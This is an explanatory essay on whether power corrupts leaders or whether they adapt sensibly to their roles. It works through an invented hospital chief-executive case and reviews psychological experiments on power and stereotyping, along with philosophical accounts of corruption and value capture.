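# Is the way power changes leaders corruption or rational adaptation to the role?

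## Power, roles and three changes seen in people who gain power

Social psychologists have studied how power changes people since the early 1970s. Three changes recur in their findings. People who gain power often pay less attention to others as individuals, decide faster and concentrate harder on goals. Some researchers think that power corrupts, making its holders care about the wrong things. Others think that holders may care about the same things as before and have adapted sensibly to a job with different demands. Suspicion of power is the older view. Sturm and Antonakis (2015) recall in *Interpersonal Power* that Plato wanted to keep out of office anyone whom power would tempt into serving himself. The historian Lord Acton wrote in an 1887 letter that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely".

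An invented case shows how hard it is to tell corruption from adaptation. A doctor leads a team of ten on a hospital ward. She knows which of her junior doctors hesitates before asking for help and which nurse is looking after a parent at home. She takes a week to decide on a change to the rota because she wants to hear how it would affect each of them. Then she becomes chief executive of the hospital group, with direct authority over 300 managers and staff. Two years later she speaks of "the surgeons" and "middle management". She settles a request for new staff in five minutes. She now talks about waiting times, bed occupancy and the year's savings target.

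A surgeon who trained with her says the job has ruined her, because she used to care about people and now cares about numbers and getting her way. The finance director, who sees her every day, says she is doing the job. He points out that spending half an hour a month with each of ten people takes five hours, while doing the same with 300 people takes 150 hours, which is most of a working month. He adds that somebody has to answer the staffing requests, and that a patient waiting for a hip operation gains more from a shorter queue than from a chief executive who knows the porters by name. The surgeon and the finance director agree about what she does, but disagree about why she does it and whether her reasons are good.

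Doctors who move into management in real life report much the same tension. *The challenges of becoming and being a clinician manager* (Imran, Rog and colleagues, 2021) is based on interviews with 18 of them at a large health service in Victoria, Australia. All 18 thought of themselves as clinicians first and managers second, yet colleagues also saw them as a mouthpiece for the organisation, and they risked looking disconnected from the doctors they managed. All but one found it inconceivable to stop treating patients, because a manager who stopped might lose credibility with other doctors. A chief executive who has left the ward can therefore lose her colleagues' trust whether or not her values have changed, meaning what she ultimately cares about and how much weight she gives each thing. The surgeon's verdict is weak evidence about whether her values have changed, although he may be right.

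### Power and roles

Power here means asymmetric control over outcomes that matter to other people. The chief executive can promote a ward manager or close a clinic, and the ward manager can do nothing comparable to her. Pratto (2020) explains that most researchers treat power as a property of a relationship, not of a person, in which one party has power over another who needs things from it. So the chief executive has more power over a records clerk who needs this particular job than over a heart surgeon with three other job offers.

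Sturm and Antonakis collected 23 definitions of power and concluded that defining it as control over valued resources is too narrow. A police officer in uniform changes how people in a bar behave by walking in, and a charismatic leader moves followers without paying or punishing anyone. They prefer to define power as having the discretion and the means to enforce one's will over others asymmetrically. A hospital chief executive has power under either definition. Defining power as control over outcomes is practical for research because, as Overbeck (2010) notes in *Concepts and Historical Perspectives on Power*, experimenters can easily create such control in a laboratory. The drawback is that psychologists have tended to study the extreme case, in which the subordinate depends on the boss and the boss depends on nobody. In many organisations the boss also depends on subordinates. The chief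 executive, for example, will miss her targets if enough of the 300 stop cooperating.

A role is a social position with a purpose, duties and limits that apply to whoever holds it. Power and roles often go together, but a blackmailer has power over his victim without holding any role. A role also constrains the powerful person who holds it. Overbeck describes a theory by Hamilton and Biggart in which subordinates must obey the boss's commands and the boss must obey the expectations that come with the position. On this account, making decisions is part of what a boss owes her staff. If she refused to make decisions, impose discipline or state an opinion, people would soon stop carrying out her orders.

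Overbeck reports that observers tend to see power holders as unconstrained and acting from character, while people in power may feel tightly constrained by others' expectations or their own shortcomings. This difference does not settle who is right about the chief executive, but it is a reason to discount the surgeon's confidence that the chief executive's character explains her conduct. The chief executive's feeling that she has no choice also deserves some suspicion, because it is a convenient feeling for a powerful person.

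The surgeon and the finance director may also have different roles in mind. Managers in public services such as healthcare often rose from clinical work, and according to *Taking sides or bridging worlds?*, a study of conflict between clinicians and administrators, they were traditionally expected to defend their colleagues' independence against administrative control. By that standard, the new chief executive has changed sides. But the expectation grew up around line managers close to the ward, and it probably never fitted the head of a hospital group. *The regulation and reconciliation of hybrid professional-managerial identities in a public hospital* describes how doctors who manage must also balance doctors' interests as autonomous professionals against the collective interests of the health service. A chief executive who kept fighting for her old ward would fail to do this. Training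 widens the divide. According to *Building Relations with Radiology Administrators*, doctors learn their work in an individualist culture and feel a strong responsibility for the patient, while managers learn theirs in a more collective culture.

### The three changes

People who gain power tend to individuate others less, meaning that they notice and remember less of what distinguishes one person from another and judge more by category. They also tend to make decisions faster and act on them sooner. Finally, they tend to give more attention and effort to their immediate goals, at the expense of everything else. *How Power Affects People* (Guinote, 2017), a review of laboratory experiments, surveys of employees and studies of managers at work, describes all three tendencies.

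These tendencies have exceptions. Sturm and Antonakis list findings that power promotes stereotyping, but also a finding that powerful people were better at remembering what set individuals apart. Guinote argues that powerful people can pay close attention to others when doing so serves their goals.

A Swedish healthcare study illustrates the first tendency. In *Managers' perceptions of the manager role in relation to physicians* (2010), von Knorring, de Rijk and Alexanderson asked 18 of Sweden's 20 county council chief executives about managing physicians. Like the hospital chief executive who speaks of "the surgeons", the executives generalised, talking about "how physicians are" rather than what they or their subordinate managers did. But asking about physicians as a group invites such generalisations, and the interviews cannot show how the executives talked before they rose to the top.

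That last difficulty applies generally. If corrupt people seek power, as Sturm and Antonakis warn they may, a comparison between managers and everybody else will pick up differences that existed before anyone was promoted. Ambition is a less obvious explanation for why some of the doctors became managers. Physicians interviewed for *From shared practices to unspoken challenges*, a Swiss study, generally described becoming managers "by chance" or through ordinary career progression, with little formal training and only their former bosses to copy. Some of the Australians interviewed by Imran and colleagues took the post because nobody else would. People understate their own ambition in interviews, so this evidence is limited.

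### The dominance and functionalist perspectives

The disagreement over the chief executive reflects two older views of what power is for, which Overbeck calls the dominance and functionalist perspectives. In the dominance perspective, power serves to coerce and exploit others, and those who hold it come to want it for its own sake. Its adherents usually think poorly of human nature and believe that only social restraint keeps people from seizing what they can. In the functionalist perspective, groups need coordination and direction, so they give power to one or a few members to help the whole group succeed, and they attach rewards to the position to attract capable people. A functionalist would say that a hospital group has a chief executive because nobody could run it by asking 300 people to agree on every purchase.

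In 1938, Bertrand Russell made a related distinction between people who want power as an end and people who first want something else and then see that power would help them get it. The hospital's chief executive could be either kind, since she would talk a lot about targets whether she was using her authority to shorten the waiting lists or shortening them to keep her authority.

Overbeck thinks that psychologists have accepted the dominance perspective too easily. There have been many corrupt rulers, but not every power holder is abusive, and a science that explained only abuse would be incomplete. The political theorist Steven Lukes had objected in 1974 that the functionalist perspective leaves out what makes power worth studying, namely that some people secure the compliance of others by overcoming or averting their opposition. His objection has force in the hospital, where the savings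 target that the finance director admires may mean that a ward loses two nurses who did not agree to go. Overbeck grants that coercion is a proper subject but replies that a full psychology of power needs to cover more than that.

Both perspectives concern the purpose of power. Ziemiański (2017), in *Does Power Corrupt or Does It Facilitate Goal Attainment?*, applies them to the effect of power on the holder's mind and sorts five psychological theories by which perspective they adopt. This transfer requires some care, because a group can have excellent reasons to create a powerful post even if the post damages everyone who holds it, and power may leave a usurper's judgment intact.

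Two of the five theories fall on the dominance side. In David Kipnis's "metamorphic" model, from the 1970s, bosses who see subordinates comply take credit for what the subordinates do, think less of them and keep them at a distance. Susan Fiske argued in 1993 that power holders rely on stereotypes because they do not need to know their subordinates, are too overloaded to find out about them, or want to dominate them. Guinote's situated focus theory is at the functionalist end. She argues that power frees people to concentrate on whatever matters most in a situation and ignore the rest.

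Ziemiański finds both perspectives in the remaining two. Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson proposed in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (2003) that power activates the tendency to pursue rewards, which makes powerful people less inhibited, quicker to rely on automatic judgement and inclined to see others in terms of their usefulness. Magee and Smith argue in *The social distance theory of power* that people who depend less on others feel more distant from them, and that this distance makes them less responsive to what others think and feel and leads them to think about goals more abstractly.

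The sorting takes a good deal of judgement. Guinote calls Fiske's theory functionalist because in it attention follows motivation and thinking serves action. Ziemiański puts the same theory on the dominance side because he finds in it only mechanisms for keeping or increasing one's dominance. Looking at Fiske's three reasons separately helps explain the disagreement. The finance director excuses the chief executive on the grounds of overload, while the surgeon suspects a wish to dominate. The third reason, not needing to know one's subordinates, could support either view. The theory allows for all three reasons but does not identify which applies in a given office.

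"Functional" is also ambiguous. Ziemiański applies it to mental processes that help achieve the power holder's goals as well as the group's, whether those goals are good or evil. He even calls powerful people's over-optimistic plans functional, reasoning that the optimism comes from a strong focus on the goal. So a theory can count as functionalist without implying that the leader's conduct benefits the group. If the chief executive's real aim were a larger hospital group with her name on it, her single-mindedness would be functional in this sense, but the surgeon would still have reason to complain.

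Magee and Smith's theory is the strongest challenge to the hope that psychology alone can decide between the surgeon and the finance director. They attribute both the loss of interest in other people and the stronger focus on goals to the power holder's sense of distance, and Ziemiański concludes that the corrupting and useful effects of power then seem inseparable. If they are right, finding the mechanism behind the chief executive's conduct would not show whether to call the result corruption.

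The answer matters for an AI system that works for her. She is its principal, the person or body whose wishes or values it should serve. If the system relies on value learning, it infers those values from her behaviour, statements and feedback. From two years of five-minute decisions, it could wrongly infer that she has stopped caring about individual staff when she only lacks the time. Or, if power has made her contemptuous of them, it could learn that contempt and act on it throughout the hospital group.

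## What counts as corruption and what counts as role adaptation

The surgeon and the finance director both judge the chief executive's values from her conduct. Conduct is a poor guide to values because other things shape it too. Rosenberg (2009), in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, describes the standard view in economics that preferences and expectations together determine people's choices. A man who carries an umbrella when his neighbour doesn't may hate getting wet more, or he may have heard a different forecast. A leader's conduct also depends on her resources, including time, and on the duties of her role.

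All four could explain why the chief executive settles a staffing request in five minutes, when she once took a week over a rota. She may care less about how her staff fare, which would be a change in values. She may have come to believe that long consultations rarely alter the decision. She certainly has less time per person, since she could settle six other requests in the half hour she might spend with one ward manager. And she has a new duty to treat all the wards alike, which stops her from giving old colleagues a longer hearing. She could care about the ward manager as much as before and still cut the meeting short, because she now gives up more elsewhere when she spends time on one person or case.

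This way of explaining conduct is easy to abuse. With some ingenuity, the finance director could always find a cost or a belief that changed when the leader's conduct did, and so never admit that her values had changed. His explanation is more credible if it also predicts what she will do next. If her meetings are short because she lacks time, they should get longer when she has more.

### Two definitions

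Role adaptation is a change in conduct by a leader who still cares about the same things to the same degree, and whose new conduct serves them nearly as well as the demands and limits of the new role allow. Suppose the chief executive still wants junior doctors to feel able to ask for help. She has adapted if she now relies on ward managers to notice who hesitates, and checks that they do. If she only hopes that somebody notices, her values may be intact, but her conduct doesn't serve them well enough to count as adaptation. How well it serves them is a matter of fact and doesn't depend on her own opinion.

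People's conduct in a role may get worse even when they are doing the best they can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Corruption* describes a court system that loses funding over decades, leaving too few magistrates, with too little training, to handle a growing number of cases. Their judgments get worse. If neither they nor anyone else could do anything about it, the entry classes this as corrosion of the institution and probably not corruption. A chief executive with 300 people to manage may likewise know her staff less well than she would like, and still be doing about as much for them as the job allows.

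Corruption is a change in a leader's values, or a departure from them, that the role's legitimate purpose does not call for and that people can criticise for that reason. For example, a chief executive's values have changed if she has come to despise her staff. She has departed from her values if she would still sincerely say that staff matter but lets her own convenience decide every case.

This is broader than the popular definition of corruption as a public official's abuse of power for private gain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that definition leaves out a boxer who takes money to lose a fight, since boxers hold no public office. It also leaves out police officers who fabricate evidence from a misplaced sense of justice, since they gain nothing. So the surgeon does not need to show that the chief executive has profited from her position. His complaint is closer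 to what the entry calls personal corruption, the spoiling of someone's moral character. Some of the virtues a person can lose this way, such as compassion, belong to anybody, while others belong to a role, such as a judge's impartiality or a journalist's objectivity. A chief executive could become a worse person as her compassion wore away and still be a good official who kept honest accounts and treated every ward fairly.

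The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Corruption* allow that people can become corrupt without intending or foreseeing it, and can even be blameless for it. This matters because when a job changes a leader's values, it probably does so gradually, and the leader may be the last to notice.

### Why purpose is a moral question

Whether the chief executive's values have changed is a factual question, even if nobody can answer it with confidence, but whether her role called for the change is a moral one. Suppose she used to put the patients on her own ward first and now gives equal weight to patients in every hospital in the group. Her values have changed, but few people would call her corrupt, because they think the head of a hospital group ought to care about all its patients. That judgment depends on a view of what the position is for, which they could not get from any record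 of her conduct.

Philosophers disagree about how to establish what an institution is for. Seumas Miller, whose causal theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, defines institutions by the human goods they exist to provide, such as knowledge in the case of universities. Lawrence Lessig assumes only that institutions have purposes, which may or may not be good. On his view, a university that competes in a market could decide to put profit ahead of educational standards, just as a shop may put it ahead of service.

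Suppose the hospital group's board decides to put savings ahead of care, and the chief executive gradually comes to share its priorities. Lessig's reasoning implies that the group has changed its purpose and she has changed with it. Miller's reasoning implies that a hospital still exists to treat the sick, so her new values betray that purpose. Miller and Lessig could agree on all the facts about her conduct and motives and still disagree about whether she is corrupt. Philp (1998), in *Corruption*, calls any precise account of what corruption is "inherently controversial".

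The word "legitimate" adds a further moral judgement. Mitchell (2024) argues in *On corrupt institutions* that an institution can itself be corrupt, depending on the motivation behind its rules. If the owners of the hospital group had set the chief executive's targets so that they could close wards and sell the land, that purpose would not excuse what she did to meet them. Emanuela Ceva and Maria Paola Ferretti avoid relying on purposes because they consider them too vague or contested in politics. They ask instead whether an official's reasons fit the mandate of her office, meaning what she was given its powers to do, and within what limits. But people can also disagree about what a mandate covers.

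### Four further possibilities

Many changes in a leader's conduct fit neither definition. A common reason is that the leader is honestly mistaken about what the role needs. The chief executive's predecessor may have told her that the board expects a same-day answer to every staffing request, when the board would happily wait a week. She still cares about the wards, but her false belief leads her to serve them badly.

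Not every false belief is an excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two police officers who both think they are doing right. One fabricates evidence to convict someone, which the entry counts as "noble cause corruption" despite the good intention. The other offers inadmissible evidence because a senior officer has wrongly assured him that it is admissible. He also undermines a fair trial, but he is not corrupt, because he could not reasonably have known. By this standard, the chief executive's excuse would hold if she had good reason to trust her predecessor. It would weaken if three ward managers had told her that the board was in no hurry and she had not checked. It would fail if she mistakenly thought that nurses' views do not matter, because that mistake is moral, not factual.

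A leader may also keep a habit after the need for it has gone. During a winter flu outbreak, the chief executive has to decide everything within minutes. By June the wards are quiet, but she still does. What was role adaptation in January is now poor management, though her values are the same. But habits do not always stay separate from character. Aristotle thought that habits largely make up character, so that a coward is someone who habitually runs away. If the chief executive slows down when told the outbreak is over, she only had a bad habit. If she resents the suggestion, the surgeon has a better case.

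Sometimes power reveals values a leader already had. Suppose she consulted the nurses on her ward only because they could make her life difficult, and stopped once they no longer could. Power has not corrupted her, because she has the same values and still acts on them. This is not role adaptation in any useful sense either, because she stopped when she no longer had to hide her indifference, not because the new job required it. The surgeon would be wrong that the job has ruined her, although he might be right that she should never have got it. She could also do corrupt things in office, such as giving contracts to friends, without the office having made her any worse.

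Finally, role adaptation can become a change in values. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how this may happen in *Value Capture* (2024). People whose values are rich, subtle or still forming enter a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, often a number. If that version comes to dominate their decisions without being adapted to their own values, they have undergone value capture.

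Nguyen accepts some uses of numbers. Someone who wants to be healthy can count steps, review every few months whether the counting helps, and stop if it does not. She is still guided by her own idea of health, so Nguyen does not regard this as capture. In what he calls application capture, people describe their values as before but use the number to judge whether they have lived up to them. An academic may still say he loves truth while judging his articles entirely by their citation counts. In wholesale capture, people also describe their values differently, like someone who chose a career for the joy of it and now cares only about the money.

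The chief executive could pass through each of these stages. In her first year she uses waiting times as a rough guide to whether patients are getting the care they need, and checks them against complaints and death rates. In her third year she still talks about patient care, but she rejects a plan for longer appointments because it would lengthen the queue, without asking whether patients would be better off. By her fifth year she says that her job is to cut waiting times. In the first year she is adapting to her role, in the third she is departing from values she still professes, and by the fifth her values have changed. Nguyen reports seeing many cases of capture begin with such an innocent use of a number, but he does not measure how often this happens.

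He also draws on research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder into the *US News and World Report* rankings of American law schools. Before the rankings, some schools prepared students for corporate work and others served poor local communities. Serving poor communities did not raise a school's rank, and schools that fell in the rankings lost donations and applicants, so most gave up their distinctive missions. Nguyen points out that administrators had to respond to this pressure even if their own values had not changed. Most prospective students seemed to care about the rankings directly, and assumed they should attend the "best" school on the list. Espeland and Sauder studied the students' online discussions, and people may talk about rankings online more than they care about them. Still, the comparison shows that one ranking can change some people's conduct through incentives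 and other people's through their values.

Value capture is not always corruption. Nguyen thinks it is sometimes worth its drawbacks, because a clear number motivates people and is easy to explain. A hospital group might reasonably want a chief executive who cares about waiting times. But if she cares about nothing else, she has forgotten why shorter waits matter, and it is hard to see how a hospital's legitimate purpose could require that.

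### Efficient for what?

The finance director's main argument is that the chief executive's new conduct is efficient. The economist Herbert Simon regarded efficiency as neutral, since people decide which benefits they want and efficiency means getting them at the lowest cost. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg disagrees. In *What could possibly be wrong with “efficiency”?* (2014), he observes that most people who hear that a restaurant is efficient think of quick service, not good food. He argues that in practice efficiency means measurable efficiency. Costs are usually easier to measure than benefits, and economic effects easier than social ones, so the pursuit of efficiency favours cutting costs and ignoring social harm. He made the same case in 1982 in *A Note on that Dirty Word “Efficiency”*. His examples include governments that cut spending on health care while the quality of care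 declined, though he offers no figures.

Mintzberg's criticism does not invalidate Simon's definition, because the problem is how people use the word "efficiency". But even under Simon's definition, nobody can judge whether an action is efficient without knowing its goal. Goodwin points out in *Is efficiency always the goal?* that the policy that gets the most health or fairness from given resources may differ greatly from the one that gets the most market value.

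Suppose the chief executive refuses her old ward a second night nurse. The refusal saves a year's salary and helps meet the group's savings target, but it works against her earlier values, because junior doctors who were afraid to wake a consultant used to ask the second nurse for help. The remaining nurse now works without a break, and patients wait longer for pain relief. The saving is real, but her conduct counts as adaptation to the role only if it serves her earlier values well. Her present values cannot be the test, because if she had come to care only about savings, refusing the nurse would serve them perfectly.

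Harm to the ward does not prove corruption either. If she has always cared most about treating as many patients as possible, and the saved salary pays for more operations, the refusal may serve her unchanged values. The night nurse would still be right to complain about the harm to her.

### Three test cases

A surgeon at the scene of a train crash spends a minute with each casualty. She walks past a man screaming with a broken arm to reach a silent woman who is bleeding to death. In her clinic she would have sat down with the man and explained what would happen. She wants to help her patients as much as ever, and at the crash she helps them most by treating the most urgent injuries first. This is role adaptation, even if she misjudges one casualty in the rush. If she still gave patients in her clinic only a minute each a month later, she would have kept a habit she no longer needed. If she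 had come to think of people in pain as a nuisance, her values would have changed.

A judge refuses to read a private letter in which a defendant's mother begs for mercy. Before her appointment she would have read it and probably written back. Unlike the surgeon, she has time, but her duty of impartiality now forbids her to read the letter. If she still cares about the defendant's family and listens carefully to whatever his lawyer may properly say in court, she too has adapted to her role. Calling this adaptation assumes that a role can justify treating people this way, which is a moral claim. If she stopped listening to the lawyer, her change would no longer count as adaptation, since impartiality does not require her to ignore the defendant's circumstances.

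The definitions do not settle whether a manager who stops learning his staff's names has been corrupted or has adapted. If he has moved from a team of 12 to a region of 400, and he makes sure that local managers know their own staff, he has probably adapted. If he still manages only 12 people, and in his previous job he learned everyone's name in the first week, lack of time is a poor explanation. He might wrongly believe that bosses should keep their distance, or he might only ever have cared about names when he needed favours. To choose between these explanations, one would need to know how many people he manages, what he cared about before, what he believes about his job and what he does with the time he saves.

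So the surgeon and the finance director could both be wrong about the chief executive. She might have misunderstood what the board wanted, or never have cared about her staff. They could also both be right. She might settle staffing requests quickly because 300 people need her time, and also have begun to enjoy overruling the doctors who used to be her equals. Magee and Smith's theory traces the harmful and useful effects of power to the same social distance, which is a reason to expect such mixtures. One useful effect Ziemiański lists is that powerful people act more consistently with the values they declare. A chief executive changed in both ways would pursue shorter waiting lists more faithfully than she could on the ward, while caring less about the burden this put on nurses.

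## Seeing subordinates less as individuals

Much of the case that power spoils how leaders see other people goes back to an experiment David Kipnis published in 1972. Kipnis had 28 business students supervise workers on a simulated job without meeting them. He told half the students that they could raise or cut a worker's pay or transfer the worker, while the other half could only use persuasion.

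*Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013), an honours thesis, reports the results of Kipnis's experiment. Supervisors with formal powers tried to influence their workers 198 times and relied on persuasion in only 32 attempts, or 16 per cent. Supervisors without powers used persuasion every time, but they had no other option, so their opinions of the workers are more revealing. Supervisors with powers rated their workers lower, and the more often they had tried to influence the workers, the less they valued them. Those without powers were almost three times as likely to attribute a worker's effort to the worker's own motivation. When Kipnis asked whether they would like to meet a worker for a coffee or a Coke, 79 per cent of supervisors without powers said yes, compared with 35 per cent of those with powers.

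These results fit the surgeon's account of his old colleague. If the chief executive paid doctors a bonus for discharging patients before noon, and discharges then sped up, she might conclude that doctors hurry only for money. She would respect them less and see less reason to get to know them. Someone who took the job with a good opinion of her staff could come to think less of them just by using the tools the job gave her.

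Part of the sequence is reasonable, though. A supervisor who raises a worker's pay and then sees more work cannot tell whether money or pride motivated the worker. That justifies some doubt about the worker's motives, but not a lower opinion of their abilities. Declining the coffee could express contempt, but a supervisor who may have to cut someone's pay next week also has a good reason not to become friends with them.

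Kipnis's study was also small. With 14 supervisors in each group, the difference over coffee was about five people against eleven. MacLellan searched for a published replication and asked several experts in the field, but found none. In his own small pilot study, supervisors with formal powers used them in only one of 16 attempts to influence a subordinate, and their ratings of subordinates did not obviously differ from those of supervisors without such powers. MacLellan suggests that openly using power may have become less acceptable since 1972. His pilot, with 28 attempts in total, is too small to establish that, but it gives some reason to doubt that Kipnis's figures hold for bosses in general.

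Later research gives Kipnis some support. *Power and Social Information Processing*, a review by Schmid Mast, Khademi and Palese, cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) that found a correlation of 0.29 between having power and evaluating other people negatively. A correlation of 0 would mean that the two are unrelated, and 1 that they always rise together. Differences in power account for roughly 8 per cent (0.29 squared) of the variation in how negatively people judge others, so the tendency is real but has many exceptions.

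### Stereotyping by default and by design

Fiske's power-as-control model holds that powerful people stereotype others because they don't need to pay attention to them, are overloaded or want to dominate. The model concerns failing to tell people apart, which is different from thinking badly of them. *Power and Cognition*, a University of Connecticut teaching page, explains that people without power have good reason to notice details, because the details help them predict what the powerful will do to them. A ward manager who wants an extra nurse will learn that the chief executive is more generous before lunch, but the chief executive can do her job without knowing when the ward manager is in a good mood.

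Fiske originally attributed the wish to dominate partly to who gets power, since people with dominant personalities may both seek high positions and tend to stereotype. If so, the position has not changed them, and a hospital could reduce stereotyping more by choosing better managers than by limiting the power managers have.

In 2000 the psychologists Goodwin, Gubin, Fiske and Yzerbyt tested the model and separated two ways in which powerful people might stereotype. They stereotype by default when they pass over information that contradicts a stereotype, because nothing obliges them to take it in. They stereotype by design when they give extra attention to information that confirms it. If a chief executive who thinks surgeons are arrogant skimmed a report of a surgeon apologising to a patient, she would be stereotyping by default. If she then read a complaint about a surgeon who shouted,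 and went through it a second time, she would be stereotyping by design. Being busy could justify the skimming but not the second reading, which takes extra time.

In one experiment, Goodwin and her colleagues gave some participants 30 per cent of the say over which high-school students would get an internship, and gave others no say. Everybody then read the applicants' files, two of which contained details that matched stereotypes of Hispanic people. The researchers timed how long participants spent on details that did and did not fit the stereotypes. Those with power gave relatively more of their attention to the details that fitted.

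Another experiment measured what participants based their liking of other people on. The researchers asked participants how much they liked various college majors and personality traits, then introduced four people with particular majors and traits. Some participants would have power over these people, and others would be under their power. Those without power based their liking almost entirely on the traits. Those with power relied equally on the traits and the major, which is a category rather than a fact about the individual's character.

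Overbeck and Park, in *When Power Does Not Corrupt* (2001), question how much the reading times show. Someone may spend longer on a detail without remembering it better or believing it. They also point out that participants in these experiments either had some power over people they knew only from files or expected to assign tasks to a worker they would never deal with. Real bosses hear from their subordinates repeatedly and have to answer them. Judging people partly by their major is a mild offence, since an employer may have good reason to care what an applicant studied. Judging them by ethnicity would be far more serious, but the evidence on that point comes from reading times.

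### People as instruments

The surgeon might accept that the chief executive can tell her staff apart but still complain that she cares only about what they can do for her. Gruenfeld, Inesi, Magee and Galinsky studied this possibility in 2008, in *Power and the objectification of social targets*. According to Schmid Mast and colleagues, powerful people are more likely to see those they deal with as means to their goals. MacLellan notes that powerful people may be more inclined to approach a subordinate they regard as useful, so seeing subordinates this way does not always mean avoiding them. This complicates Kipnis's finding about the coffee.

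Seeing people as useful is not wrong in itself. The head of a hospital group has to know which anaesthetist can run an extra operating list, and the anaesthetist would probably be annoyed if the head didn't know. But the anaesthetist would have a complaint if the head noticed only usefulness, or judged people useful for helping her career rather than patients. An experiment in which powerful people approach whoever serves their goal cannot distinguish these cases, because the experimenter sets the goal.

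Researchers have also reported that powerful people see others as less than fully human. Medical Xpress (2013) describes two experiments at the University of Colorado Boulder with about 300 psychology students. In the first, the researchers randomly made each student a manager or an assistant in an imaginary hiring task. Assistants listed applicants' strengths and weaknesses from their CVs, and managers used the lists to decide whom to hire. Schmid Mast and colleagues, who reviewed this work, report that people with more power described others as having fewer uniquely human qualities. Because the roles were assigned at random, it is hard to attribute this result to the kind of person who seeks power. But the managers' task was to use an assistant's list, which gave them little reason to think about the assistant's hopes or memories.

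According to the same review, powerful people also tend to dehumanise those affected when they make drastic decisions. A chief executive closing a ward may find the decision easier if she thinks about beds rather than the porter who has worked there for 20 years. That could help her bear a painful duty, much as some professions regard a degree of detachment as part of the job. It could also let her avoid asking whether the ward needs to close.

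### The distance between leaders and staff

According to Magee and Smith's social distance theory, leaders feel distant from people they do not depend on. People tend to think in less detail about distant things. UConn explains that a leader who feels distant from her subordinates has less empathy for them and focuses on the gist and the main features. She could therefore think of 40 people as just "the surgeons" without feeling contempt for them or being overloaded.

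The theory predicts that the chief executive will see her staff less as individuals but will be quicker to spot patterns across wards that nobody working on one ward could see. It leaves open whether her values change. Less empathy might mean that a nurse's distress matters less to her, or only that she thinks of it less often. A ward manager could test this by telling her about one nurse's difficulties at home. If she responds as she would have done on her old ward, distance has changed what she hears about but not what she cares about. If she listens to the whole story and is bored by it, the surgeon's suspicion looks stronger.

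### When powerful people individuate better

In two of their three main experiments, Overbeck and Park found that powerful people were better at telling their subordinates apart, the opposite of what one would expect from the accounts above. In the first, 82 students exchanged e-mails while playing either a professor or a student. Professors decided what to do about students' requests, and students had to accept the decision. Participants thought they were writing to one another, but a computer sent every message from a script.

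Each participant received three e-mails from each of four scripted correspondents, who were irresponsible, rigid, competent or ignorant. Every e-mail contained one detail relevant to the request and one irrelevant detail. For example, a student called Jim wanted to meet on Friday because he had only just started an assignment, and mentioned that he used to play on the amateur golf circuit. Participants playing students received the same details about their professors.

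Afterwards the participants wrote down everything they remembered, matched each of the 24 details to its sender, rated the correspondents' personalities, and judged how similar each pair was. Those who had played professors did better on all four tasks. They matched 8.48 of the 12 relevant details to the right person, compared with 4.68 for those who had played students, and 7.07 of the irrelevant details, compared with 5.08. In the recall task, their advantage was mostly in remembering relevant details.

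The first experiment was open to two objections. First, the participants were students in real life, so they may have found the professor's role more interesting, or tried to behave as they thought a good professor should. Second, professors had to use the details to make a decision, whereas students could read the reply and forget it. So in the second experiment, with 84 participants, the powerful played judges and the powerless played attorneys, roles that none of them had held. Attorneys also had to summarise every reply and say what they would do next, which made them think about the contents.

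The judges still did better than the attorneys. According to the article's text, they matched an average of 7.81 details of each kind out of 12, and the attorneys 4.88. The attorneys' figure is probably a mistake, because the article's breakdown gives them 6.28 relevant and 5.38 irrelevant details, an average of about 5.8. The judges' advantage was therefore nearer two details than three, but still clear. They also remembered more and were better at recognising personalities. The only task on which they showed no reliable advantage was judging how similar the correspondents were.

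This is a serious problem for the view that power alone makes people inattentive to subordinates. Overbeck and Park suspected that the powerful participants felt responsible for the people who wrote to them. When they made some participants' power more prominent in a small pilot study, those participants reported feeling more responsible for the powerless and more concerned about meeting their needs.

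### What happens when the job gets larger

Judges in the second experiment only had to answer the people below them, whereas most real leaders, including the hospital's chief executive, have other work to do. In the third experiment, with 86 participants, Overbeck and Park therefore gave judges a court to run as well. Besides the e-mails, judges received six memos with questions to decide, such as whether to hear family cases only on Tuesdays and Thursdays after a judge retired. Attorneys read about the same questions but only summarised what the judges had decided. To limit the experiment's length, the researchers cut the correspondents from four to three and the e-mails from twelve to six.

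The judges moved some of their attention to the memos. They said they gave 47 per cent of their concern to running the court, while attorneys gave it 36 per cent. Judges spent an average of 231 seconds on an e-mail, and attorneys spent 562. Judges still remembered more of what the e-mails contained, but they were no longer better than attorneys at matching what had happened to who had done it. They matched an average of 5.08 details of each kind out of 6, and attorneys matched 4.87, a difference small enough to be chance.

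The hospital's chief executive might similarly remember that a ward had run short of night staff and that somebody had offered to swap shifts, but not who. Her five-minute decisions are also a poor basis for judging her, because the time people in the experiment spent on a message did not reliably show how much they took in.

Overload, one of Fiske's three reasons, is the obvious explanation, but a further study by Overbeck and Park counts against it. Participants had to remember a string of digits, which had nothing to do with their role, while dealing with the e-mails. The powerful participants' advantage remained virtually unchanged, whereas being responsible for the court had apparently removed it. The researchers conclude that a further task interferes with knowing subordinates when it is also important and relevant to the person in power. This is better evidence for the finance director's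 view, that the chief executive has turned to other parts of her job, than for a general claim that busy people fall back on stereotypes.

The scores complicate this conclusion. Everybody found the third experiment's matching task easier because there were fewer people and details to keep apart. The percentages in the table below come from the averages for relevant and irrelevant details.

| Experiment | Duties of the powerful role | Powerful: details matched | Powerless: details matched | Expected from guessing |
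|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Answering students | 65% | 41% | 25% |
| Second | Answering attorneys | 65% | 49% | 25% |
| Third | Answering attorneys and running the court | 85% | 81% | 33% |

The judges with a court to run matched a larger share of details than the judges without one. Their advantage over the attorneys disappeared because the attorneys caught up, and with both groups above 80 per cent, a difference would be hard to detect. The similarity judgements do not have this problem. In the third experiment, attorneys correctly saw that some pairs were more alike than others, while judges rated all the pairs about equally. The powerful did worse than the powerless on that measure, but on the others they lost some or all of their advantage without falling behind.

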